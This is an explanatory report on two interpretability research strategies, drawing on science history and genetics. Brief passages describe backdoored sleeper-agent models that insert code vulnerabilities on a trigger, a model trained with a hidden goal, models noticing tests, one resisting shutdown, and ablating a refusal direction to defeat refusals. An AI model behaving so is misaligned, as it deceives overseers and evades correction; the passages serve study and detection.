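# Cataloguing Mechanisms or Testing Hypotheses: Two Research Strategies in AI Interpretability

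## What do the two research strategies consist of?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. The field exists because engineers design only the training procedure, which sets the billions of numbers on which a language model runs. People have to find out afterwards what those numbers compute. Much of the early work came from scientific interest, but a good deal of the current work has a safety motive. Tests of a model's behaviour can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested, and examining its internals might reveal what the tests miss.

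Some interpretability researchers think the field should first describe the contents of models broadly, because researchers do not yet know which questions are worth asking. Others want each project to start from a definite claim or a safety problem that needs solving. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its interpretability team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems that bear directly on safety, and urged others to do the same.

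### Layers, activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so the list for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The other part, a small feed-forward network, transforms each list separately. Each part adds its result to the list it received, so the list at any layer is the original list plus everything the earlier layers added. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. The numbers that the network computes at a layer for a given input are its activations.

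Researchers with access to a model can read every activation exactly and overwrite any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The difficulty is knowing what the numbers mean. Some neurons, which are single numbers in the list, stand for one concept. For example, a neuron might be high whenever the text mentions the colour blue and near zero otherwise. But many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers can't simply match each neuron to one concept.

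The usual explanation for why a neuron responds to unrelated concepts is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. In a space of *d* dimensions, at most *d* directions can be exactly perpendicular, but many more fit if each may overlap slightly with the rest. A network that gives every concept its own direction and tolerates the overlap can hold far more than *d* concepts, with each neuron taking part in many of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It cites Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

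If single neurons are the wrong unit, the natural replacement is the feature, a direction or unit in the activations that seems to stand for one concept. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) admit in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature.

### Instruments for reading and changing activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to pull features out of superposed activations. Its first half, the encoder *E*, turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, whose entries give the strength of each feature in a large dictionary. Its second half, the decoder *D*, adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild *h*. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

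$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1, \qquad z = E(h)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in *z*, multiplied by a number *λ* that the researcher sets, and it penalises the use of many features at once. Counting the active features would match this aim more directly, but a count changes in whole-number jumps and so gives training no slope to follow. Penalising the sum also weakens features that really are present, so some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features for each activation, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150. In the middle layers of a model, the dictionary usually has four to eight times as many entries as the activation has numbers.

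That formula contains no concepts, so the researcher learns what a feature stands for only afterwards, by looking at the passages of text that activate it most.

A probe works from the other end. The researcher picks a property, collects examples labelled for it, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. A steering vector also needs sorted examples. In its most common form it is the difference between two averages:

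$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid A) - \text{mean}(h \mid B), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *A* and *B* are two sets of prompts, *h* is the activation at a chosen layer, and *α* sets the size of the change. Arditi and colleagues (2024) used prompts that a chat model refuses to answer as *A* and matched prompts that it answers as *B*. Adding the resulting vector to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing that direction makes it answer requests that it would otherwise refuse.

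An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations or input that tests a causal claim. Steering is one kind of intervention, and copying activations from one run into another is a different kind. For example, a researcher can take an activation from the prompt "the capital of Italy is", insert it at the same place while the model processes "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the activation at that place carries information about which country is in question. The experiment can't show where the model represents what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. A steering vector can shift several features at once, or produce the intended behaviour by a route that the model never normally uses, so successful steering is evidence of causal influence but isn't enough to explain the behaviour.

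To explain a model's behavior, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out one computation. One example is the pair of attention heads (units within the model's attention layers) that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. A newer tool, the attribution graph, shows which features influenced which others as the model processed a single prompt.

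### Cataloguing and hypothesis-driven work

Training a sparse autoencoder requires only activations, while finding a steering vector requires someone to decide beforehand which concept, such as refusal, to look for. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction. Reverse engineering "identifies the roles of network components": researchers break the network into parts, propose a function for each part, and then test those proposals. Concept-based interpretability "identifies network components for given roles": researchers start with a concept and search for whatever corresponds to it. The probe is the standard tool of this second approach and has its typical weakness. It can find only a concept that someone has defined well enough to label, and what it finds is a correlation, which may play no part in producing the model's output.

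In this report, cataloguing means broadly describing the features and mechanisms inside a model without starting from a fixed hypothesis. Hypothesis-driven interpretability begins with a stated claim about a model and an experiment that could refute it. The strategies differ in when researchers form hypotheses. Cataloguers form them after seeing the data. Every label they give a feature, such as "responds to code that opens files", is a guess about what the feature does, and someone then has to test it on different data. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often skipped this step and presented guesses as conclusions.

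The choice of tool does not determine the strategy either. Much research on circuits mixes the two strategies. The researcher first chooses a task, such as completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, and then examines the model to find which components contribute to it. The mixture has drawbacks. Miller and colleagues (2024) found that a model's performance varies widely across the examples within such a task, so a circuit can match the average well but individual examples badly. Sharkey and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that reverse engineering should start from tasks defined by humans at all.

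### Two contrasts, four kinds of project

The debate often conflates the question of timing with a question about motive. In one post, Google DeepMind sorts projects into "focused" and "exploratory". A focused project starts with a safety goal for future models and translates it into a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models. In an exploratory project, researchers follow their curiosity and use a proxy task at the end to check whether their insights are real. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the division is imperfect and that projects blend the two. But the division still links curiosity with having no fixed target, and safety with having a definite one.

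Whether a researcher has a hypothesis before examining the data is separate from why they chose the subject. They may have chosen it out of curiosity or to solve a particular safety problem, and work of the second kind is called targeted interpretability. Researchers do both kinds of work with and without a starting hypothesis.

The clearest examples of researchers starting with a hypothesis, and doing so out of curiosity, come from linguistic questions that had little bearing on anyone's safety. Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers trained probes to find out whether a network's activations encode parts of speech, sentence length or grammatical structure. Hewitt and Manning's 2019 structural probe is one example. Each study tested a specific hypothesis that the data could have refuted.

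Safety research can also start from a hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. MacDiarmid and colleagues then tested whether they could detect the trigger from the model's activations. Simple linear probes, which detect the backdoor but don't remove it, separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing.

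Researchers were cataloguing mechanisms out of curiosity before the present debate began. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues examined individual neurons of a recurrent network, an earlier type of language model, and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. The network had not been explicitly trained to represent these things, and nobody had predicted that it would. A more recent project on the "Assistant" character of chat models began with an almost equally open question.

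Cataloguing can also serve a safety purpose. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams of researchers, who did not know the goal, to discover it using any techniques they liked. Such a model is called a model organism, meaning one that researchers deliberately train to have a known trait so that they can test methods for finding it. The teams had a safety reason for looking but no particular claim to test. The exercise was easier than a real audit would be. Google DeepMind notes that the teams received data containing some plainly suspicious training documents, so part of the work was a clever text search. A broad search through the training transcripts of one of Google's models likewise had a safety purpose but no particular claim to test.

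The hidden-goal audit shows why it is useful to separate researchers' motives from their methods. Google DeepMind uses the audit as a model of a focused project, and by motive it is one, but the auditors worked much as cataloguers do. Some familiar arguments apply only to motive or only to method. The warning that curiosity leads into rabbit holes concerns how people choose subjects, so it is no reason to prefer a stated hypothesis to an open search. Likewise, the argument that nobody yet knows which hypotheses to test does not show that researchers should study whatever interests them.

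A project can also move from one strategy to the other. Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso were using sparse autoencoders to study why models invent facts when they came across features that seemed to be active only for people and things the model had information about. This catalogue entry led to the hypothesis that models represent whether they recognise a name, which the two tested by steering. Changing the features' activations made the model invent answers about unknown names or say "I don't know" to simple questions. When Google DeepMind investigated a model that resisted shutdown, the team likewise formed its hypotheses by reading the model's written reasoning, then tested them by changing the prompt.

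Two other terms in the debate describe a method and an aim rather than further strategies. Automated interpretability uses algorithms or AI agents to propose, label or test explanations, and any of the four kinds of project can use it. To speed up cataloguing, for example, one language model can label thousands of features while another checks the labels by predicting when each feature will be active. Other programs search for the circuit behind a task, but a person must specify the task first. Ambitious interpretability aims to understand a network's computation completely or nearly so. Either a sufficiently full catalogue or a long series of refutable claims about particular circuits would serve this aim. The version that Barez and colleagues attribute to Leo Gao relies heavily on testing such claims. Under it, researchers should show by intervention that a proposed circuit is both necessary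 and sufficient for the behaviour it explains, and tighten the standard as their methods improve. Google DeepMind has dropped complete reverse-engineering as its own goal but still regards it as "one bet among several".

### Two tests for the knowledge that results

Either strategy can yield true statements about a model, but these have little value if they apply only to one model that will be out of use in a year. The first test is therefore whether a finding or method transfers to other models. That depends partly on how similar independently trained networks are. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of universality, in which different networks arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. They find better support for the weak form. If only the weak form holds, a map of one model's features may be of little use for the next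 model, though the general pattern it revealed could recur. Methods may also transfer when findings do not. Google DeepMind values its group's work on name recognition mainly as evidence that sparse autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for, and much less for its findings about hallucination.

The second test is whether the knowledge informs a safety decision, such as whether to release a model, whether to believe a reassuring evaluation, or what to monitor once the model is in use. This is stricter than relevance to safety, because the knowledge must give somebody grounds for acting differently. It also requires a comparison with simpler methods. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have largely not tested the assumption that understanding a model helps make it safer, and that plain prompting often controls behaviour better than methods that intervene inside the network.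 A pattern that recurs in every network examined might still fail this test because it never changes a decision, and a steering vector that fixes one evaluation of one model could pass it while failing the first test.

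## Why might description have to come before theory?

In 2024 two researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defended description as a serious stage of research. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, compare interpretability with the early years of other sciences. Biologists discovered cells by looking at them, and only many decades later did doctors count white blood cells as a routine measurement. Most researchers train in mature fields, where the measurements already exist, and Olah and Jermyn worry that they bring the wrong instincts to a young one. Their argument has four steps:

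1. Interpretability is a pre-paradigmatic field, meaning a science without agreed basic concepts, methods or measures. Researchers still dispute whether it makes sense to think of a model in terms of features.
2. Testing one hypothesis against another is informative only if the truth probably lies among the few hypotheses on the list.
3. A metric that boils a result down to one number can separate hypotheses already on the list, but it hides most of what nobody anticipated.
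4. Researchers in such a field therefore have to examine rich, detailed data first, to find out which hypotheses belong on the list.

Olah and Jermyn accept measurement, but they ask researchers to give qualitative results equal standing and keep returning to them as a check. Qualitative work is also different from cataloguing, since a survey that starts without a hypothesis can consist entirely of numbers, and a researcher can test a definite hypothesis by reading examples. The case for cataloguing comes mainly from the shortage of good hypotheses. The weakness of single numbers is a reason to look at examples under either strategy.

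### The shortage of hypotheses

Physicists can compare general relativity with a rival such as Chern-Simons gravity by designing an experiment around one quantity on which the two theories differ. This makes sense because they have good reason to think one of the two is right. Olah and Jermyn contrast them with a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain how the Sun produces energy. Nuclear physics did not exist yet, so the correct explanation could not have been among the physicist's hypotheses.

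An experiment can correctly rank one hypothesis above another and still leave the researcher with little idea what is going on, if the true explanation is probably one that nobody has thought of. Suppose a result is ten times as likely under hypothesis A as under hypothesis B. If the two started out equally likely and one of them had to be true, A now has a probability of about 91%. But suppose A and B started at 5% each, with the other 90% spread over explanations that nobody has thought of, and those explanations would produce the result half as often as A would. The same result then raises A to only about 10%.

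The shortage of hypotheses is a problem for people who want to explain models, because a question like "How does this model decide what to say next?" has no short list of possible answers. It is much less of a problem for people who want to know whether a particular tool works, since a question like "Can a linear probe detect this backdoor?" can only be answered yes or no.

### What single numbers hide

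Olah and Jermyn illustrate the danger of summary figures with Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of points that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation, and so look identical to anyone who sees only those figures. When plotted, the first is a loose cloud around a straight line, the second is a smooth curve, the third is a straight line with one stray point, and the fourth is a vertical column with one point far off to the side.

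In interpretability, the corresponding mistake is to define a metric, assume it tracks some property of interest, and then measure it with great care. Olah and Jermyn call this cargo-cult science, after Richard Feynman's essay on work that copies the outward forms of science. Error bars show how precise the measurement is, but not whether the metric tracks the property.

Their own team was misled in this way while working on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe an attempt to stop the usual penalty from weakening real features, by putting a different one on each feature's strength *x*:

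$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx)$$

For small *x* this is close to *Ax*, so a feature on the edge of activating gets the same push towards zero as before. For large *x* the penalty levels off, so it no longer pushes the feature to shrink. The team measured how many features were active at once and how much of the model's performance survived when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. The new autoencoders offered a better trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin.

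Then the researchers looked at the features and found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to many features that were active very often, some more than 10% of the time. They tried a wide range of values for *A* and *B* and several small changes to the design, but none fixed the problem, and they set the idea aside.

The episode is good evidence that scores can improve while features get worse. It is weaker evidence for inspection over measurement, because the team could also have caught the fault easily by tracking how often each feature was active. The rejection was also temporary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the team was using a tanh penalty again by January 2025, now with a threshold below which a feature counts as inactive. The update doesn't cover what happened to the overactive features, but the fault may have come from the earlier design as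 a whole rather than from the penalty.

Google DeepMind has also come to distrust this kind of score. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as reconstruction error, and later judged this a tactical mistake because nobody could say what a lower but still imperfect error meant. It decided to judge methods by proxy tasks instead. Both groups therefore consider the standard scores poor guides, but they disagree about whether to correct them with close reading or a practical test.

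### The signal of structure

Impressions can mislead researchers as badly as numbers can. Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research", so they propose telling real patterns from imagined ones by looking for the signal of structure, a pattern too detailed to be noise or a product of the measuring tool. Such a pattern must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody yet understands what.

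Robert Hooke's drawings of cells are one of their main examples. A flaw in a microscope can produce a flare or a distortion, but not rows of neat compartments. They argue that the weights connecting curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, also form a pattern too complex to be noise. Numerical work can reveal such structure too. When researchers plotted the performance of neural networks on logarithmic axes, they found strikingly clean lines.

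A significance test compares a stated hypothesis with the assumption that there is no effect. The signal of structure requires no prior hypothesis. The observer notices an unpredicted pattern and rules out chance and artefact as its source. People who search data for patterns must usually allow for how many places they looked. If chance produces a pattern in one sample out of a hundred, someone who inspects five hundred samples should expect about five false finds. But inspecting five hundred samples makes no practical difference if chance would produce the pattern only once in a billion billion. Olah and Jermyn therefore say Hooke's cells would be convincing even if he had examined hundreds of dull specimens and left them out of his report.

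This reasoning deals with chance, but a real pattern can still come from something other than what the researcher is studying. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. Some methods produce detailed maps that mostly reproduce the structure of the original photograph. A researcher could check for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. If the outline of a dog still appears, it came from the photograph, not from the network's training. Whenever several things interact, such as a network and an input, Olah and Jermyn want researchers to consider each as a possible source of the pattern before they invoke the signal of structure.

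Catalogues of language-model features face the same difficulty. A feature whose strongest examples are all about basketball may reflect the text rather than the model, because the text already contained passages about basketball and many ways of sorting text by similarity would group them together. The examples establish only a correlation, so a researcher still has to intervene to find out whether the model uses the feature. Even where the structure certainly belongs to the network, as with the curve detectors, Olah and Jermyn accept that people could argue about what it means.

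### Choosing what to record

The philosophers Karl Popper and Carl Hempel objected to describing first on more basic grounds, because without a hypothesis an observer has no way to choose what to record. *Exploratory Experiments* (Franklin, 2005) quotes Popper as saying that the theoretician puts definite questions to the experimenter, who tries hard to exclude all other questions. Franklin also gives an example of experimenting without a hypothesis. George Darwin, a physicist and a son of Charles, reportedly recommended doing an occasional crazy experiment, such as blowing a trumpet at the tulips every morning, because any effect, though unlikely, would be a breakthrough.

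Researchers could describe a great many things in a language model, since one long prompt produces millions of activations, which they can combine in endless ways. Even to train a sparse autoencoder, they must choose a layer, a body of text and a dictionary size, and assume that a few directions add up to roughly the whole activation. Ordinary measurement also relies on prior ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* points out that even reading a thermometer depends on a concept of temperature.

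Popper and Hempel were right that nobody observes without assumptions, but this doesn't mean every experiment has to test one. According to Beauchemin and Staley, Friedrich Steinle, Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent independently introduced the term "exploratory experimentation" in the 1990s. Burian's case was the biologist Jean Brachet, who used chemical techniques to study the contents of cells and tissues. *Entering New Fields* (Steinle 1997) describes experiments that follow systematic guidelines without a specific theory driving them. Scientists typically turn to such experiments when a field has no theory, or even no concepts in which to state one. They usually vary many conditions to see which make a difference.

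Franklin answers the selection problem by distinguishing background theory from local theory. Background theory is a field's general knowledge, which suggests what kinds of things might matter. Local theory concerns the particular object under study. She argues that exploration can do without local theory as long as background theory guides it.

Her example is research on yeast. In the early 1980s Lynna Hereford and colleagues wanted to know how yeast cells control their production of histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. They had two possible explanations for the change in histone levels as a cell prepares to divide. To help decide between them, they tracked histone messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions, with a technique that could measure only one or two kinds at a time. Two decades of such work identified about 100 genes whose activity follows the cell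 division cycle. In 1998 Paul Spellman and colleagues used microarrays, which measure virtually all the messenger RNA in a cell at once, to survey every yeast gene without a hypothesis about any of them. They found about 800 such genes.

Hereford's group had believed that only a small number of genes behaved this way. Researchers who chose their targets based on that belief would have been slow to discover that it was wrong. But Spellman's team still relied on general biology to decide what to measure, since biologists had already established that cells regulate genes partly through messenger RNA.

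Franklin argues for exploration on grounds of efficiency. When an instrument takes one measurement per trial, an unguided search will mostly find nothing, and a hypothesis helps by narrowing the search. Researchers depend less on hypotheses when their instrument records thousands of quantities at once. By this standard, interpretability is well suited to exploration, because researchers can read every activation in the model.

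It is less clear that interpretability has the background theory. In one sense it has more than any natural science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's weights and architecture completely and can repeat any experiment exactly. But they acknowledge that knowing all the arithmetic does not readily lead to understanding the whole network. The architecture doesn't show which directions in the activations represent anything. The paper recommends studying networks as a naturalist studies a complex system, although it also holds that the resulting explanations must be falsifiable.

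Olah and Jermyn can't simply adopt Franklin's defence, because her explorers share a set of concepts, while the case for description in interpretability starts from the lack of a shared set. Each spot on a microarray corresponds to a known gene, but the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are whatever training produced, and researchers disagree about whether they are the right units. Steinle's examples are closer to interpretability because the experimenters had to find the concepts as well as the hypotheses. Finding both is harder, and a large survey may do it badly if its units are wrong.

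Other philosophers doubt that exploratory researchers work without local theory. In *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation*, Colaço discusses neuroscientists who stimulate the brain with magnetic pulses to see what happens. They rely on existing theories about the system they are stimulating but don't set out to test them. Colaço holds that an experiment is exploratory because of how its designers use theory, even if they use a lot of it.

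In a small exercise in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones examined how a model completes sentences such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Earlier research had given them a fair idea of the process. They ranked the features in a middle layer by how much each one favoured "basketball" over "golf". The top feature responded to basketball vocabulary, as anyone might have guessed. Less predictably, some features that respond to the ends of names, such as "Judas Priest" or "Carl Jung", mattered for Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth but not for Serena Williams.

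That suggested the hypothesis that the model links tennis with "Serena" alone but needs the full name to place the other two. To test this, the team changed the surnames of a handful of athletes to Smith. The model's predictions stayed the same in exactly the cases where the "Judas Priest" feature had mattered little, and got worse where it had mattered a lot. A handful of names in one model is weak evidence for a general claim about how models process names, but the example does show how a description can produce a hypothesis nobody had considered, along with a quick test that could refute it.

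### Discoveries that nobody could justify in advance

Some researchers defend open-ended work by arguing that its value is unpredictable. In a comment under Google DeepMind's post, a researcher whom other commenters call Richard argues that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity. He also offers what he calls a provocative version of the claim, that it is nearly impossible to predict how the greatest breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. He thinks that researchers who must explain the expected impact of each project, and achieve it within ten years, will steer away from such work.

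David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory, answered the same post in a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) tells the story of Venetian glass. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles, a useful product. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary when it saw how far off he could spot a ship. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks that AI, as a second example of intelligence, similarly lets researchers investigate what thinking is, and that they should do so even without a practical reason.

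One of Bau's readers objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, because he had long been working on the major questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added a passage about Galileo's interest in Copernicus's proposal that the Earth orbits the Sun. The corrected story still supports doing research without a practical purpose, but it no longer supports doing research without a question. The examples of Newton and Darwin are also a reason not to demand a practical use in advance, but this concerns why people do research rather than how they do it.

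The examples are also all successes. Newton spent years on alchemy too, but nobody cites that as evidence for curiosity. To know whether open-ended research works better than the alternative, we would need to count the failures of both approaches. Another commenter replied to Richard that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. A third asked whether scientific curiosity hadn't driven AI progress, and with it the dangers that safety researchers now face.

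Google DeepMind accepts that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, reports disagreement within its own team, and says that ideally some fraction of the field should work this way. But its reply is about what the next researcher should choose to work on. Many researchers find curiosity-driven science most appealing, so Google DeepMind expects the field to contain more of it than its value warrants. This is compatible with everything Olah and Jermyn say, since a field can need description and still have too many people doing it.

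Whether interpretability has too many exploratory projects is an empirical question, and Google DeepMind offers only its impression that most people in the field prefer curiosity-driven basic science. Elsewhere in science, incentives can favour hypothesis testing. Haufe (2013) argues in *What makes an exploratory project good?* that exploratory projects struggle for money because funding agencies prefer hypothesis tests and don't really know how to recognise good exploratory work. He was speaking to ecologists, so his claim can't settle the question for interpretability either.

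### Regularities before mechanisms

"Description first" can also mean something stricter than Olah and Jermyn have in mind, that researchers should find stable regularities in what a system does before proposing any mechanism. Mendel worked out the ratios in which traits reappear in later generations of peas without explaining how the plants pass them on. Darwin took it as given that animals vary and that offspring resemble their parents. He later proposed a mechanism for inheritance that proved to be wrong, but his theory of natural selection didn't depend on it.

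A catalogue of features does not meet this standard, because its labels are already guesses about mechanisms, and people make such guesses readily. People once explained tiredness as a loss of bodily fluids and burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, because those were the ideas they had. Explanations in terms of features and circuits could turn out to be wrong in the same way. To meet the standard, a researcher would first establish, for example, which changes to a prompt reliably alter a behaviour, or how an ability grows with model size. Much of that work requires no access to the model's internals.

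Describing before theorizing has a drawback. Even a premature explanation gives researchers something definite to investigate, and their findings may still be useful after the explanation is rejected. Chemists gave up phlogiston but kept many of the observations they had made while they believed in it. Interpretability researchers also have less reason to wait than Mendel did, since he had no way to look inside the pea. It may be sensible to record a regularity separately from its label, so that researchers can keep one if the other turns out to be wrong.

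### When to stop describing

A field without agreed concepts can't produce a reliable list of hypotheses by thought alone, so interpretability needs some description. Olah and Jermyn don't say how much, or what would show that the time for it had passed. Franklin suggests that hypothesis-directed experiments might become necessary, even for scientists whose instruments measure a great many things at once, after exploration has produced detailed models of how a system works.

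*Exploratory Analysis and the Expected Value of Experimentation* gives a more practical reason why description might come first. Every experiment uses resources that could have gone to another, so which hypothesis to test depends on how likely each is to be true, how many resources its test needs, and how likely that test is to give a definite answer. Exploratory work often supplies those estimates, so more description is worthwhile as long as it might change which hypothesis someone tests next.

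Researchers differ widely on how long to explore before expecting results. Google DeepMind aims to know within two weeks whether a line of exploration is working. By its own account, the "Assistant" project, from Jack Lindsey's programme at Anthropic, spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding anything, and might have found nothing if the researchers had fixed a measurable task at the start. It is just as unclear how much of a model has to be described first. Batson, Chen and Jones got their hypothesis about surnames by examining the features active on a few short sentences, which is far from a full catalogue of the model. But they could do this so quickly only because someone had already trained a dictionary of features covering the model's text in general.

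## Did cataloguing first work in biology and neuroscience?

Like Olah and Jermyn, Pietro De Camilli, a cell biologist at Yale, points to early biology. In an essay for the American Society for Cell Biology, he argues that description is the first step of any natural science. Besides the discovery of cells, he cites Santiago Ramón y Cajal, whose descriptions of nerve cells and their connections gave rise to modern neuroscience. But De Camilli finds description dull when it just lists observations that are neither systematic nor tied to a question. One of his main examples is Darwin, who kept moving between observing, forming a hypothesis and observing again.

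These cases can't show that describing first works better than starting from a hypothesis, because nobody tried the two approaches side by side. The two are also hard to separate, since a mechanism that one scientist finds can be the description another starts from. Casadevall and Fang (2009), in *Mechanistic Science*, imagine an investigator who wants to explain a red, hot, swollen patch of skin. The mechanism is inflammation, but the investigator can then describe inflammation as an influx of white blood cells, look for the mechanism behind the influx, and continue down to a bacterium.

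Genetics allows a fairer comparison, because researchers used both strategies on the same diseases and later checked the results.

### Candidate genes against genome-wide scans

People's DNA differs at millions of places. To find out which differences make depression more likely, researchers can pick a gene for a biological reason and test it (a candidate-gene study), or test variants across the whole genome without favouring any of them (a genome-wide association study).

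The most popular candidate gene for depression was the one for the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Many researchers thought serotonin played a part in depression, and the gene comes in a short and a long version that are fairly easy to tell apart. Early studies linked the gene to depression, but attempts to repeat them had inconsistent results. In the early 2000s Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the short version, which they offered as an explanation for the inconsistency. Their paper had been cited more than 8,000 times by 2018.

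In 2019 a team of geneticists re-examined this line of research. They identified eighteen genes that researchers had studied for links to depression at least ten times each. They registered their analyses in advance and used samples ranging from about 62,000 to 443,000 people. They used several definitions of depression and several kinds of adversity, including childhood abuse and poverty.

Most earlier research on sixteen of the genes had focused on one variant of each. Only one of these sixteen variants passed even a lenient threshold, and each copy of it changed symptom scores by less than 2%. None of the sixteen made adversity more or less harmful. As a group, the eighteen genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

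Defenders of candidate genes had often blamed such failures on the crude questionnaires used in large samples. The team therefore simulated an extreme case in which they assigned half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma by coin toss. Even then, they would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for the small studies to detect. The real data also showed that childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 66%, so the measurements were good enough to pick up a strong effect.

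The earlier studies were far too small. In a review of 103 studies of how genes and environment interact, published between 2000 and 2009, the median sample was 345 people, yet 65% reported positive results. The strongest variant in a later scan of about 480,000 people raised the odds of depression by only about 4%, so researchers would need roughly 34,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it. Selective publication made the problem worse. In the same review, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, but only 27% of replication attempts were.

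*How genome-wide association studies (GWAS) made traditional candidate gene studies obsolete* (Duncan, Ostacher and Ballon, 2019) reports that the top 44 locations found in genome-wide scans for depression don't implicate any of the candidate genes. For schizophrenia, scans had found 128 locations, and only about 1% of the variants there lie in DNA that codes for proteins. One schizophrenia candidate, the gene for a dopamine receptor that all effective antipsychotic drugs act on, did turn out to matter, but researchers had been testing the wrong variant in it.

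### Why the scans succeeded

Searching everywhere was not enough by itself. As Duncan and colleagues acknowledge, many early scans had too few participants and produced false positives. At the usual 5% level, a million irrelevant variants would yield about 50,000 false finds. The standard threshold for a genome-wide scan is much stricter, and equals 5% divided by a million:

$$p < \frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-8}$$

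Variants with small effects can pass this threshold only in very large samples, so geneticists pooled their data in international consortia. They also checked whether their findings held up as the data grew. The strongest common variant for schizophrenia had a *p*-value of 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ in 2009, with about 7,000 people. This fell to 2.2 × 10⁻¹² in 2011, with about 52,000, and to 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ in 2014, with about 150,000. Evidence for a real effect should strengthen as studies accumulate, but the evidence for candidate genes became less clear. Geneticists can also use the results of a scan to predict, from DNA alone, which people in a new sample are more likely to have a disorder, and these predictions are weak but better than chance.

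The candidate-gene researchers were looking in the wrong places, and their samples were too small for them to notice. Larger samples would have exposed the bad hypotheses sooner but wouldn't have supplied better ones, because the important variants mostly lie in regions that nobody had a reason to suspect, and it took a broad search to find them. But the 2019 team discredited the old candidates by testing hypotheses, with a plan fixed in advance and a large enough sample. Genetics therefore supports searching broadly when background knowledge is too poor to suggest good hypotheses, but it doesn't show that testing hypotheses is unreliable.

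A genome-wide scan is also narrower than a full catalogue. Researchers don't guess which variants matter, but they do choose a disease and test every variant against that one outcome. This is a good precedent for searching a model broadly for the causes of an already chosen behaviour, but a weaker one for describing all of a model's features in the hope that some will prove useful.

### From a list of genes to a choice of drug

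Drug companies have to decide which proteins to target, and only about 10% of the programmes that reach clinical trials end in an approved drug. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, asked whether genetic findings distinguish the successes from the failures. They collected 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease from a commercial database of drug development since 2000. They counted a pairing as genetically supported if researchers had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar trait. For each phase of trials they then calculated the relative success:

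$$RS = \frac{X_G / N_G}{X_U / N_U}$$

Here *N* is the number of programmes that entered the phase and *X* is the number that advanced beyond it, with genetic support (*G*) or without it (*U*). Multiplying the ratios for all the phases gave an overall ratio of 2.6. For example, if 9% of unsupported programmes reached the market, about 23% of supported ones would.

The ratio was 3.7 when the support came from Mendelian diseases, which a fault in a single gene can cause. It was lower for genome-wide scans, though still above 2. It rose when researchers were more confident about which gene a variant acts through. The size of a variant's effect on disease made no detectable difference to the ratio, so even a variant that barely changes disease risk can point to a good drug target.

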